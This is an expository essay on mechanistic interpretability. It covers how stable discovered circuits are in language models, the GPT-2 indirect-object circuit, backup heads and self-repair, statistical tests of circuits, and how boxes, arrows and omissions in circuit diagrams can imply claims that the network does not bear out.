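In large models, programs usually choose the circuit by estimating how much each connection contributes to the behaviour, averaging the estimates over many inputs, and keeping the connections with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also measured how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's.

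| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean share of answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The good average for paraphrasing is weak evidence because it leaves out one of the three tasks. But the first row is a problem by itself, since drawing another sample from the same data often changed a large part of the circuit.

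Some of this instability comes from the models. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must name the right person. The effect of a typical connection varied across inputs by about half its average size. The faster approximations that researchers normally use increased this variation, often to more than the average effect.

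The settings of the program also matter. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in one of the Llama models. The circuits were almost equally faithful, differing from the model on about 20 and 19 per cent of inputs, but they had only three connections in common, an overlap of 0.086. This is a clear case of non-identifiability. Some other comparisons are less telling. On the naming task, the circuits from the same model also overlapped very little, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, and there is no reason to expect bad circuits to resemble one another.

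*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) separates three causes of variation, and they call for different responses.

The first source of disagreement is noise in the scoring method. The standard method changes the input gradually from a corrupted version to the clean one, and measures at each step how sensitive the output is to a connection. It gives all the steps equal weight, even if the connection's activation barely moves in some and jumps in others. The paper introduces a method that weights each step by how far the activation moves. Across four samples of 1,000 inputs each, the new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more, so better measurement removes some of the disagreement.

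Differences in wording can also produce incompatible diagrams. One paper finds a separate circuit for each input, instead of averaging over inputs, and compares the results. In GPT-2 small, on a subject-verb agreement task, the circuits fall into two groups according to the sentence template. They overlap substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. The model seems to use different mechanisms for different phrasings of what a person would call one task. Two diagrams from different templates may therefore both be right, but it would be a mistake to present either as the circuit for the whole task.

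This appears to contradict the high overlap under paraphrasing in the previous table, probably because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. Averages can be stable even when the circuits for individual inputs vary.

The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says it is "impossible" to find a comprehensive circuit for a task because there are countless templates, while the full paper's abstract says only that it may be challenging. The weaker claim is easier to defend because countless templates could still share a few circuits. The paper acknowledges, though, that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates share one. Training models to use fewer connections did not solve the problem either, because circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across different templates.

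The third kind of variation comes mostly from how researchers calculate the score. They divide the circuit's error by the size of the effect in the full model, so the same error gives a much higher score when that effect is tiny. An error of 0.1 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.2 if the model's effect is 0.5, but 20 if it is 0.005. Very bad scores on individual inputs are therefore weak evidence that the circuit is wrong.

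### Deciding when two interpretations are the same

One response is to define precisely when two interpretations are the same, so that researchers can ignore differences that don't matter. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Diagrams A and B are not equivalent by this standard, even if a few networks implement both, because N implements A but, as we saw, cannot implement B under any map.

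Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples, and they do so without having to write the interpretation down. To compare two models, they make a variant of the first by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether the first model's internal states resemble the variant's more closely than the second model's. They repeat this with the two models' roles reversed. If the models share an interpretation, each check should favour the variant only about half the time. If s is the number of checks that favour the variant in n rounds of two checks each, the score, which they call congruity, is

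congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 1 when half of the checks favour the variant and 0 when all of them do.

They calibrated the method on checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are. On the naming task in real language models, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

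This is good evidence that the method can detect real differences between algorithms. It is less useful for choosing between two diagrams of the same network, because it compares networks and doesn't check diagrams. The researcher also needs a circuit to know which parts are safe to alter, and that circuit may be as unstable as those in the previous experiments. The definition of equivalence depends on the level of detail and on which alignment maps we allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that allowing every map makes the definition trivial.

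### Preferring the shortest description

Another response is to choose the shortest explanation among those that pass. The difficulty is that length depends on the language in which we write the explanation. If we may use only AND, OR and NOT, diagram A needs four gates and diagram B needs five:

- A: (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2)
- B: (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND NOT x1)

If "and not" counts as one gate, each diagram needs three gates. If we also allow an XOR gate, one gate is enough, and the shortest explanation gives no information about how the network works.

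Even in a language where A is the shorter formula, choosing the shorter one can give the wrong answer. The network with hidden units ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) works as B describes. We can learn something about a function from the length of a formula that computes it, but not which of the possible mechanisms a particular network has learned.

The proofs by Wu and colleagues make better use of brevity, because they measure how much an explanation shortens the work of checking a particular network. An explanation that is short but wrong leaves a large gap between the idealised network and the real one, so it guarantees little. Trying every input takes time proportional to the cube of the number of permutations, while their method takes time proportional to the square. The saving should therefore grow with the number of permutations, though for permutations of five objects it was only about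 threefold. It isn't clear whether anyone could do the same for a large language model, where the right answer has no simple definition and researchers rarely have an explanation of the whole network.

### Reporting every survivor

Researchers could also publish every explanation that passes instead of choosing one. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting, along with any circuit, how much it changes when researchers resample the data, vary the settings and alter the interventions. They suggest that future methods could produce a probability distribution over circuits rather than a single circuit, and they offer their own collection of resampled circuits as a first approximation.

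Such a collection can be informative even if no single circuit dominates it. Suppose we had enlarged N by adding an exact copy of h2, with the same weights. We could then delete either copy and still get the right answers, but every surviving circuit would contain h1, so we could conclude that h1 is needed. In M, no hidden unit appears in all six surviving circuits, so the network has more than one way to produce the behaviour.

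Resampling shows how much the discovered circuit depends on the data. But a method with a consistent bias could return the same wrong circuit every time, so a stable circuit still has to pass the other tests.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* raises the possibility that we don't need a unique diagram if we only want to predict or control a network. That seems right when all the diagrams that pass the test agree about the prediction or intervention, but often they won't. Someone who relied on diagram A to stop M from answering "true" on (1,0) would switch off h1, and M would still answer "true". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a similar failure in a language model. When the experimenters used a circuit found on one sentence to encourage a plural verb in another, the model became more likely to choose a singular verb.

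## How a diagram can assert properties its object lacks

Researchers who agree about a circuit can still draw it in a way that misleads their readers. A drawing obeys the geometric rules of a flat page. If one box is to the left of a second, and the second is to the left of a third, then the first is to the left of the third, whatever the boxes stand for. The network also obeys some of these rules. Where it doesn't, a reader can mistake a property of the drawing for a property of the network.

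### Free rides and over-specificity

A simple kind of diagram can show both cases. Shimojima, in *Sketching Formal Semantics of Graphical Meaning Derivation*, imagines that Jon, Ken, Gil, Bob and Ron run a race without ties. We report the result by writing the five names in a row, each once. Under the semantic convention, a name in the nth position from the left means that the runner came nth.

Suppose the row is Gil, Jon, Bob, Ken, Ron. The convention gives meaning only to positions, but we can read more from the row. Ken's name is to the right of Jon's, so Ken finished later. Two names are between Jon's and Ron's, so two people finished between them. Shimojima calls these derivative meanings. They are valid because the convention links positions in a row to places in a race, and the two follow the same rules. If we counted positions from the right instead, "further right" would mean "earlier".

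The term "free ride" comes from Barwise and Shimojima's *Surrogate reasoning* (1995). It means that the rules of the medium make a drawing show a consequence of what we put into it. We had one earlier, when we read N's four routes off a drawing of its six connections.

Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, give an example with Euler diagrams, in which closed curves stand for sets. We know that nothing is in both P and Q, and that everything in R is in P. If we draw P and Q apart and put R inside P, R is also apart from Q, so we can see that nothing is in both R and Q. If we write the same two facts as formulas, P ∩ Q = ∅ and R ⊆ P, we have to infer the third. Stapleton and colleagues explain the difference by counting "meaning-carrying relationships", relationships on the page that we read as claims. Each formula has one, while the diagram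 has one for every pair of curves.

The row of names can also force us to add claims. Suppose we know only that Gil beat Ken. We can't show just that, because every row has to contain all five names in some order. Of the 120 possible rows, 60 put Gil before Ken, and each also gives every runner an exact place. Shimojima, in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, calls this problem over-specificity. A diagram system is over-specific when we can't use it to show certain information without also showing something that doesn't follow from it. The added claim may be true, but we have no grounds for it.

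Euler's diagrams had this problem. He drew "some A are B" as two partly overlapping circles, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a reader could also take the drawing to mean "some A are not B". For the premises "no A is B" and "some C is A", he needed three drawings, because the premises leave the relation between B and C partly open. He then looked for a conclusion that held in all three. This is a sensible precaution when there are several possible drawings and each adds something the premises don't support. But sometimes every possible drawing adds the same unfounded information, and comparing them won't reveal it.

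### Four circles that have to overlap

Lemon and Pratt (1997), in *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning*, found such a case. Students at a university can take any number of exams, including algebra (A), biology (B), chemistry (C) and divinity (D). We know four things:

1. Some student takes A, B and C.
2. Some student takes B, C and D.
3. Some student takes A, C and D.
4. Some student takes A, B and D.

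It does not follow that anybody takes all four. There may be just four students, one for each line of the list, who take only the exams on that line. If we number the students accordingly, the sets are:

- A = {1, 3, 4}
- B = {1, 2, 4}
- C = {1, 2, 3}
- D = {2, 3, 4}

Every three of these sets have a member in common, but no student is in all four.

Suppose we draw each exam as a circle and let an overlap mean that somebody takes all the exams involved. Circles are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points in a circle stays inside it. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite collection of convex regions in the plane share a point, then all of them share a point. So however we arrange the four circles, all four will overlap somewhere, and a reader will wrongly conclude that some student takes all four exams.

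For four regions, we can prove this by marking a point for each student. Point 1 lies in A, B and C, point 2 in B, C and D, point 3 in A, C and D, and point 4 in A, B and D. Four points in a plane can be arranged in only two ways that matter here:

- One point lies in the triangle formed by the other three. Suppose it is point 1. Points 2, 3 and 4 are all in D, and D is convex, so the whole triangle is in D. Point 1 is therefore in D as well as in A, B and C.
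- The points are the corners of a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross. Suppose one diagonal joins 1 to 2 and the other joins 3 to 4. Points 1 and 2 are both in B and C, so the whole of the first diagonal is too. Points 3 and 4 are both in A and D, so the whole of the second diagonal is too. The crossing point is in all four regions.

The same reasoning works whichever point is inside the triangle and whichever pairs the diagonals join.

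The proof needs all four triples. The Stanford Encyclopedia states the theorem correctly, but its version of the problem leaves out the triple A, B and D. With only the other three, we can draw C as a large circle and put A, B and D inside it in a ring, so that each overlaps the other two but there is a gap in the middle. The three required triples then overlap, but no point is in all four circles.

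The theorem also depends on the number of dimensions. Grinberg (2026), in *Helly's Theorem*, gives the example of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. Any three of its four faces meet at a corner, but no point is on all four. A solid model could therefore represent our four students correctly, even though circles on paper cannot.

Lemon and Pratt describe the circle system as over-specific, in Shimojima's sense. We can't discover the problem as we could with the runners, by drawing several versions and keeping what they have in common, because every version includes the fourfold overlap. This method would seem to confirm the false conclusion.

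We could allow regions of any shape, as long as each is in one piece. Helly's theorem would then no longer apply, but Lemon and Pratt show that this system has another limit. Their example has nine musicians, whom we can arrange in a three-by-three grid. The musicians in each row have played a piece together, and so have those in each of the first two columns. In the third column, each pair has played together, but we don't know whether all three have. Musicians who share neither a row nor a column have never played together.

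The third column may have played as a trio, but we cannot draw this. Each musician's region would have to connect the overlap for a row with the overlap for a column, without touching the regions of musicians who never play with that person. This is a version of the puzzle of connecting three houses to three utilities without crossing any lines, which has no solution on flat paper. Someone who relied on the drawing would conclude that the trio never played, even though it may have. The circles cause the opposite problem, because they add something that need not be true.

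In a later paper, *On the Insufficiency of Linear Diagrams for Syllogisms* (1998), Lemon and Pratt find similar faults in a system that uses straight lines, and draw a more general lesson about using spatial relations to represent other things.

A different convention can prevent the false conclusion about the exams. Stapleton and colleagues allow a region to represent an empty set, so a fourfold overlap does not imply that any student takes all four exams. But then the other overlaps don't imply that any student takes three exams either, so we need another way to record what we know. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how Venn used shading to mark a region as empty and Peirce added a cross to mark one as occupied. With these marks, we can record the four facts and leave the fourfold region blank. Readers then have more conventions to learn and can see less at a glance.

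### What Euclid read off his figures

Another way to avoid false conclusions is to limit which features of a drawing may be used to draw them. The philosopher Ken Manders found that Euclid did this in his geometry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Manders calls a property exact if a very slight change to the figure can destroy it, as with the equality of two angles. He calls a property co-exact if it survives small distortions, as when one region lies inside another. Euclid read only co-exact properties directly off his figures, and he assumed exact properties at the start or proved them in the text.

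For example, Euclid proves that if we extend one side of a triangle, the exterior angle is greater than either of the opposite interior angles. His proof for one of them goes as follows:

1. Take a triangle ABC and extend BC to D. The aim is to show that angle ACD is greater than angle BAC.
2. Let E be the midpoint of AC. Draw a line from B through E to F, with EF equal to BE, and join F to C.
3. Triangles ABE and CFE have two equal sides and an equal angle between them, so the triangles are equal. Angle BAC is therefore equal to angle ACF.
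4. Angle ACD is greater than angle ACF, so it is also greater than angle BAC.

Only the first half of step 4 relies on looking at the figure, which shows angle ACF inside angle ACD. Angles BAC and ACF might look unequal in a clumsy drawing, but this wouldn't matter because the text proves that they are equal. Manders suggests that the practice avoided reading exact properties off diagrams because readers would have had no way to settle disagreements about them.

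We can apply the same restriction to a drawing of N. If we move the boxes a little or bend the arrows, each arrow still connects the same two boxes, so we may read the connections from the drawing. The lengths of the arrows and the precise alignment of the boxes change, so we should not draw conclusions about N from them.

This restriction is useful but does not prevent every error. In a triangle with three acute angles, a perpendicular dropped from one corner to the opposite side falls inside the triangle, and it still does after a small distortion. But in a triangle with an obtuse angle, it can fall outside. The fourfold overlap of the circles can also survive small distortions. A feature can therefore be co-exact and still not be reliable evidence about the object.

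Logicians have dealt with the problem of the perpendicular in two ways. FG, a formal system for Euclid's geometry, produces every configuration that could result from a construction and accepts only what holds in all of them. Another system, Eu, keeps a single figure and uses rules to determine which of its features are general. The second approach seems more practical for circuit diagrams because it doesn't require a separate drawing for every possible position of the boxes, but it works only if someone has stated the rules.

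### Two values for a unit that has three

Labels can also be too specific. On N's four inputs, h1 takes three values, while the gate "OR" in diagram A can only be on or off. Someone who reads the gate literally will wrongly conclude that h1 has only one active state.

We can see the difference by running N on (0,0) and overwriting h1 with its value on each of the four inputs in turn.

| h1 copied from | h1 | y in N | Output of A, read literally | y above 0.5? |
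|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (1,1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | yes |

In diagram A, the last three interventions are identical, because each one turns "OR" on and leaves "AND" off. Read literally, A predicts an output of 1 each time, but in N the last intervention gives 2. This difference disappears if we check only whether y is above 0.5.

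A agreed with N on all 32 interchange interventions when we used the threshold. If we require y to equal A's output exactly, they agree on only 20, or 62.5 per cent, the same score that diagram B, which is wrong about N, got with the threshold. A's perfect score therefore supports a claim about whether y is above 0.5, but not about its exact value.

For N, the simplification is harmless if we only want a yes or a no. But suppose we change the network so that h2 gets its input from h1 instead of from x1 and x2:

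h2 = ReLU(h1 − 1)

On the four inputs, every unit has the same activation as before. But the network now uses the difference between h1 = 1 and h1 = 2, since h2 is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A diagram with an arrow from "OR" to "AND" could not explain this, because "OR" is on for both (0,1) and (1,1), while "AND" has to be off for the first and on for the second. No gate can give two different outputs for the same input, so the box for h1 would need three values.

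The caption to diagram A should state that "on" means "above the threshold" and that two "on" states may affect the size of y differently.

### Which features of a circuit diagram need a convention

Perini (2013) observes in *Diagrams in biology* that diagrams use relatively few of their visible features to convey information. In a typical line graph, for instance, the position of the line matters, but its width and darkness do not. She discusses a diagram of an enzyme whose three subunits can each take three forms, called loose, tight and open. The diagram uses a different wedge for each form. The wedges' shapes distinguish the forms from one another but do not represent the shapes of the subunits. Placing the wedges next to each other, however, shows that the subunits belong to the same complex.

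A reader can't work out such rules from the drawing alone, and at least five features of circuit diagrams could mislead a reader who has to guess them. The table gives an example of each. M is the network from earlier that computes exclusive or by two mechanisms, one with hidden units h1 and h2 and the other with h3 and h4.

| Drawn feature | What a reader may conclude | Where this would be wrong |
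|---|---|---|
| Sharp boxes | Each box stands for a separate piece of the network | In the small network with axes tilted by 20 degrees, both units help to encode both x1 and x2 |
| One arrow per influence | Each source has its effect regardless of the others | In N, changing x1 affects h2 only when x2 is on |
| Left-to-right order | The network computes the left box first | In N, h1 and h2 are in the same layer, and neither depends on the other |
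| Grouping | Boxes drawn together work together | In M, h1 and h3 belong to different mechanisms |
| Distance | Boxes that are closer together are more closely related | In M, distances between boxes have no counterpart in the weights |

Boxes and arrows mislead because of how we choose to draw them. We could use overlapping outlines for variables that share units, and join the arrows from x1 and x2 before they reach h2 to show that their effects depend on each other. If we keep the simpler notation, we should at least state in the caption which units or directions each box stands for, and that the effects of arrows into the same box may interact.

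Order and distance are harder to avoid because any layout on a page has them. If we draw h1 and h2 side by side, one has to be on the left, and if we stack them, one has to be on top. A transformer also has more than one order to show, since both its layers and the tokens in the text come in sequence. A left-to-right axis can represent either order, so the reader needs to know which.

Distance becomes over-specific once a diagram has four boxes, because four points on flat paper cannot all be equally far from one another. Any drawing of M must therefore place some of its four hidden units closer together than others, even if we don't want to suggest anything about how they are related. Our convention for N, that layout means nothing, avoids the problem.

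M also shows why crossings need a convention. Each of its four hidden units is connected to x1, x2 and y. Any three of these units, together with x1, x2 and y, form the houses and utilities puzzle again, so we cannot draw M on flat paper without at least one crossing. The reader therefore has to know that lines can cross without affecting each other.

Even when a convention defines what each arrow means, readers may draw further conclusions from several arrows together. Smessaert, Shimojima and Demey point out in *On the Cognitive Potential of Derivative Meaning in Aristotelian Diagrams* that the basic convention for node-and-edge diagrams covers only individual edges. But people also notice paths, and nodes with so many edges that they look like hubs.

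Whether we can trust what we read from a path depends on what the arrows mean. If an arrow means a non-zero weight, a path on the page correctly shows that a route exists in the network. But if an arrow means that one thing can affect another, a path may suggest an effect that never occurs. Take an input x1 that is always 0 or 1, followed by two units:

- p = ReLU(x1)
- q = ReLU(p − 1)

The arrow from x1 to p is correct, since changing x1 changes p. The arrow from p to q is also correct, since setting p to 2 changes q from 0 to 1. But p never exceeds 1 without intervention, so q is 0 whatever x1 is. A reader who follows the arrows from x1 to q would therefore be wrong to conclude that the input affects q.

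Identifying hubs from a diagram requires similar care. In N, h1 and h2 each have three arrows, so they look equally important, but y changes twice as much when h2 changes by 1 as when h1 does. We can count a unit's connections from the arrows, but we need the weights to know how strong they are.

A caption can rule out most of these misreadings, as long as readers keep it in mind. Peirce remarked that in the middle of our reasoning we take the diagram for "the very thing", which suggests that readers will often forget the caption. Where a misreading would change a prediction, it seems safer to change the drawing, for example by writing "0, 1 or 2" in the box for h1 and the weights beside the arrows.

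## What missing parts and missing arrows assert

Any circuit diagram omits most of the network, and readers treat the omissions as information. If a diagram of N has no arrow from x1 to y, whoever drew it may mean only that the direct effect of x1 on y is small, or may never have checked for one, but readers will naturally conclude that there is none.

### Four meanings of a missing arrow

Suppose we give N a weak direct connection from x1 to y:

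y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1·x1

The outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) become 0, 1, 1.1 and 0.1, so the network still computes exclusive or with a threshold of 0.5. Our six-arrow drawing doesn't show the new connection. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a missing arrow means.

| A missing arrow means | What would refute it | Verdict on our drawing |
|---|---|---|
| No influence | Any change in y when we change x1 and hold h1 and h2 fixed | False, because y changes by 0.1 |
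| Small influence | A change in y above a stated limit | True if the limit is 0.2, false if it is 0.05 |
| Held constant | A wrong answer when we fix the missing connection's contribution at a stated value | True for the average, 0.05, since all four answers stay right |
| Not examined | Nothing we could find in the network | Neither true nor false |

Omitting connections because each has a small influence can mislead, since small influences add up. If the drawing omitted ten connections like this one, each would be under a limit of 0.2, but together they would raise y by 1 whenever x1 is on, and the network would give the wrong answer on (1,1).

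All our drawings have relied on the "held constant" condition. None of them shows the bias of h2. We could leave it out because it never varies, but raising it from −1 to 0 stopped N from computing exclusive or.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model has several kinds of blanks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the wrong one, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 per cent of the time.

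The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. A head "attends" to a position in the text when it reads information from there, and most of the classes work in sequence:

1. Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
2. At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Four induction heads do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John", where they find the information from step 1.
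3. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pick up this record and steer the next heads away from "John".
4. Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
5. Two negative name mover heads push the other way and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging makes the model's mistakes less costly.

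The seventh class contains eight backup name mover heads, which do little until something removes the name movers.

Some of these labels have good evidence behind them. When the experimenters simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first appeared. Reversing both signals changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John". The labels of the duplicate token and induction heads are less certain, and the paper lists checks that its authors did not have time to run.

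Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the arrows. They ran the model on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and stored the output of one head. They then inserted this output into the original run, but only along the direct routes to a chosen receiver. They froze all the other heads but let the MLP outputs change. An arrow between two heads can therefore stand for an effect that passes through an MLP, even though the diagram shows no MLPs.

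When an MLP is missing from the diagram, it mostly means that the MLP was not examined. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. It would therefore be false to say that the missing MLPs have no influence. Most have a small influence individually, but their combined influence is large.

For the other heads, a blank means that the experimenters held the head's output constant, replacing it with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. This average preserves the grammar of the sentence but loses the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it determines that the next word should be a name.

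### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness, which compares the circuit with the full model. When they held every head outside the circuit at its average output, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model stay similar when we damage both in the same way. Let F be the average score on the task and K any set of parts of the circuit. Then

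incompleteness for K = |F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|,

and it should be small for every K.

The example of M, which computes exclusive or by two mechanisms, shows what this adds. The circuit {h1, h2} is perfectly faithful to M. But if K contains both h1 and h2, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, which then answers "false" every time and is right on half of the inputs. M still has h3 and h4 and is right on all of them. The incompleteness is therefore 50 percentage points, which reveals the mechanism that the diagram left out.

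The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. But a search that built up K one head at a time to make the score as large as possible found sets scoring up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. So some of what the diagram leaves out matters a great deal once certain heads are removed. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the paper doesn't explain why their scores are so high.

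Minimality tests the parts that the diagram shows. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gives a clearly different circuit score from removing K alone. This requirement is weak because the experimenters may choose a different K for each head. Every head passed, but the smallest differences were only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

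### Heads that take over when others are gone

While checking for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. They called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". The two negative heads also changed, and one began to push the output towards the right name.

A part can play a role even if removing it changes little. Removing the name movers changes little because backup heads replace them, and removing the backups has little effect because the name movers are still working.

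We can build the same situation into N by adding two units:

- b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 − h2)
- z = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)
- y = h1 − 2·h2 − 2·b − 2·z

On the four ordinary inputs, b and z are both 0, and y is the same as before. The table shows what happens on (1,1), where y should be 0.

| Units set to zero | b | z | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
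| h2 and z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 and b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing any single unit in the table has no effect. But b is a backup for h2, while z can never switch on. In the intact network, b and z have the same activations, the same weight into y and the same ablation effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such pairs can exist, so no score based only on these three measurements can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant part.

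Their remedy is to measure each part's ablation effect twice, with the primary parts present and with them removed, and to rank the parts by how much the effect grows. The effect of b on y grows from 0 to 2, and that of z stays at 0. In GPT-2 small, they removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, this rate fell to about 40 per cent, so the method was detecting backups for the name movers in particular. Adding the heads it found to a circuit without backups cut incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, which left about half of the gap. A researcher also has to know the primary heads before starting.

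This compensation, called self-repair, occurs in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a language model was recalling facts, removing one attention layer made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair on ordinary text for many heads in the later layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The repair was imperfect, so removing these heads usually still made a small but noticeable difference. An ablation is therefore more likely to understate a part's importance than to hide it completely.

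### Is the backup asleep?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a "backup" part waits for a failure and then switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two directions in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved the signal along these directions in steps, rather than deleting it, from its normal value to the value it takes for the opposite answer, and measured how other parts responded.

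Most parts changed roughly in a straight line across the steps, whereas a part that responds only to a failure should stay flat at first and then jump. Lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the response at two intermediate steps, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the part's range or less. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a clear link to it, and 52 of those opposed it. On this account, deleting the signal unmasks opposition that was already present.

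Unit b fits this description better than its name suggests. If we gradually lower h2 from 1 to 0 on the input (1,1), b rises just as gradually from 0 to 1. Unit b is inactive in the intact network, but the weights connect h2 to b, so a drawing of the wiring should include that connection. Ahmad and colleagues similarly found that they could partly predict a link's strength from the weights alone.

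If they are right, many diagrams are missing arrows that belong there even when the network is intact. The evidence for the IOI circuit is good but incomplete. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed the straight-line pattern and three did not. All seven pushed against the signal. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that the heads that took over already had a slight positive effect before the removal, so "dormant" seems too strong for most of them.

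### The score depends on how the parts are removed

The 87 per cent figure does not test the arrows in the IOI diagram, because Wang and colleagues held whole heads at their averages and left every connection among the remaining heads in place, whether or not they had drawn it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that most studies do something similar, and that this can overstate a circuit's faithfulness because the parts can use connections that, according to the diagram, do not exist.

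Miller and colleagues repeated the test on the same circuit and changed one choice at a time:

- Removing every connection outside the circuit, instead of every head, gave much higher scores. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.
- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
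- Ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies also gave lower scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging, instead of averaging first, gave higher scores.

The score also varied widely between sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit does much better or much worse than the model on many sentences.

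Such differences can change which arrows belong in the diagram. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its mechanism is known. The program reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries the position of each character, and this information is the same for every input. If we replace the connection's activation with its value from another input, nothing changes, so the arrow seems unnecessary. But if we replace it with zero, the position information disappears and the program fails.

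The two results are answers to different questions. Without the arrow, the diagram is correct if a missing arrow means "held constant" and wrong if it means "no influence". An earlier study tested three search programs on this transformer by replacing activations with values from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit needed under zero ablation. The programs appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit that matched the replacement method, all three could recover it perfectly.

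### Testing a circuit as a statistical hypothesis

A score of 87 per cent means little unless we know what a bad circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the claims behind a circuit into three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
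- Independence: after we remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the experimenters added random paths to the circuit and removed a connection from one of them.

The independence test is the most direct check on whether a diagram leaves out relevant parts of the network. If the rest of the network still does better where the full model does better, some of the relevant information was outside the diagram.

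They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and behaved as correct circuits should. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three tests. About 20 per cent of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the year-comparison circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

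This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that every head in the IOI circuit matters, because a head can be necessary even if several of its arrows are not. In the earlier test, the experimenters tested heads rather than arrows, chose which other heads to remove before testing each one, and had no irrelevant parts for comparison.

The failures are more informative than the passes. For equivalence and independence, a circuit passes when the test finds no significant discrepancy, which can also happen because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real fault. They also compared the circuits with random ones, and found that the IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90 per cent of the model. It is therefore not an arbitrary selection of parts, even though a part or arrow missing from it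 can't be assumed to have no influence.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

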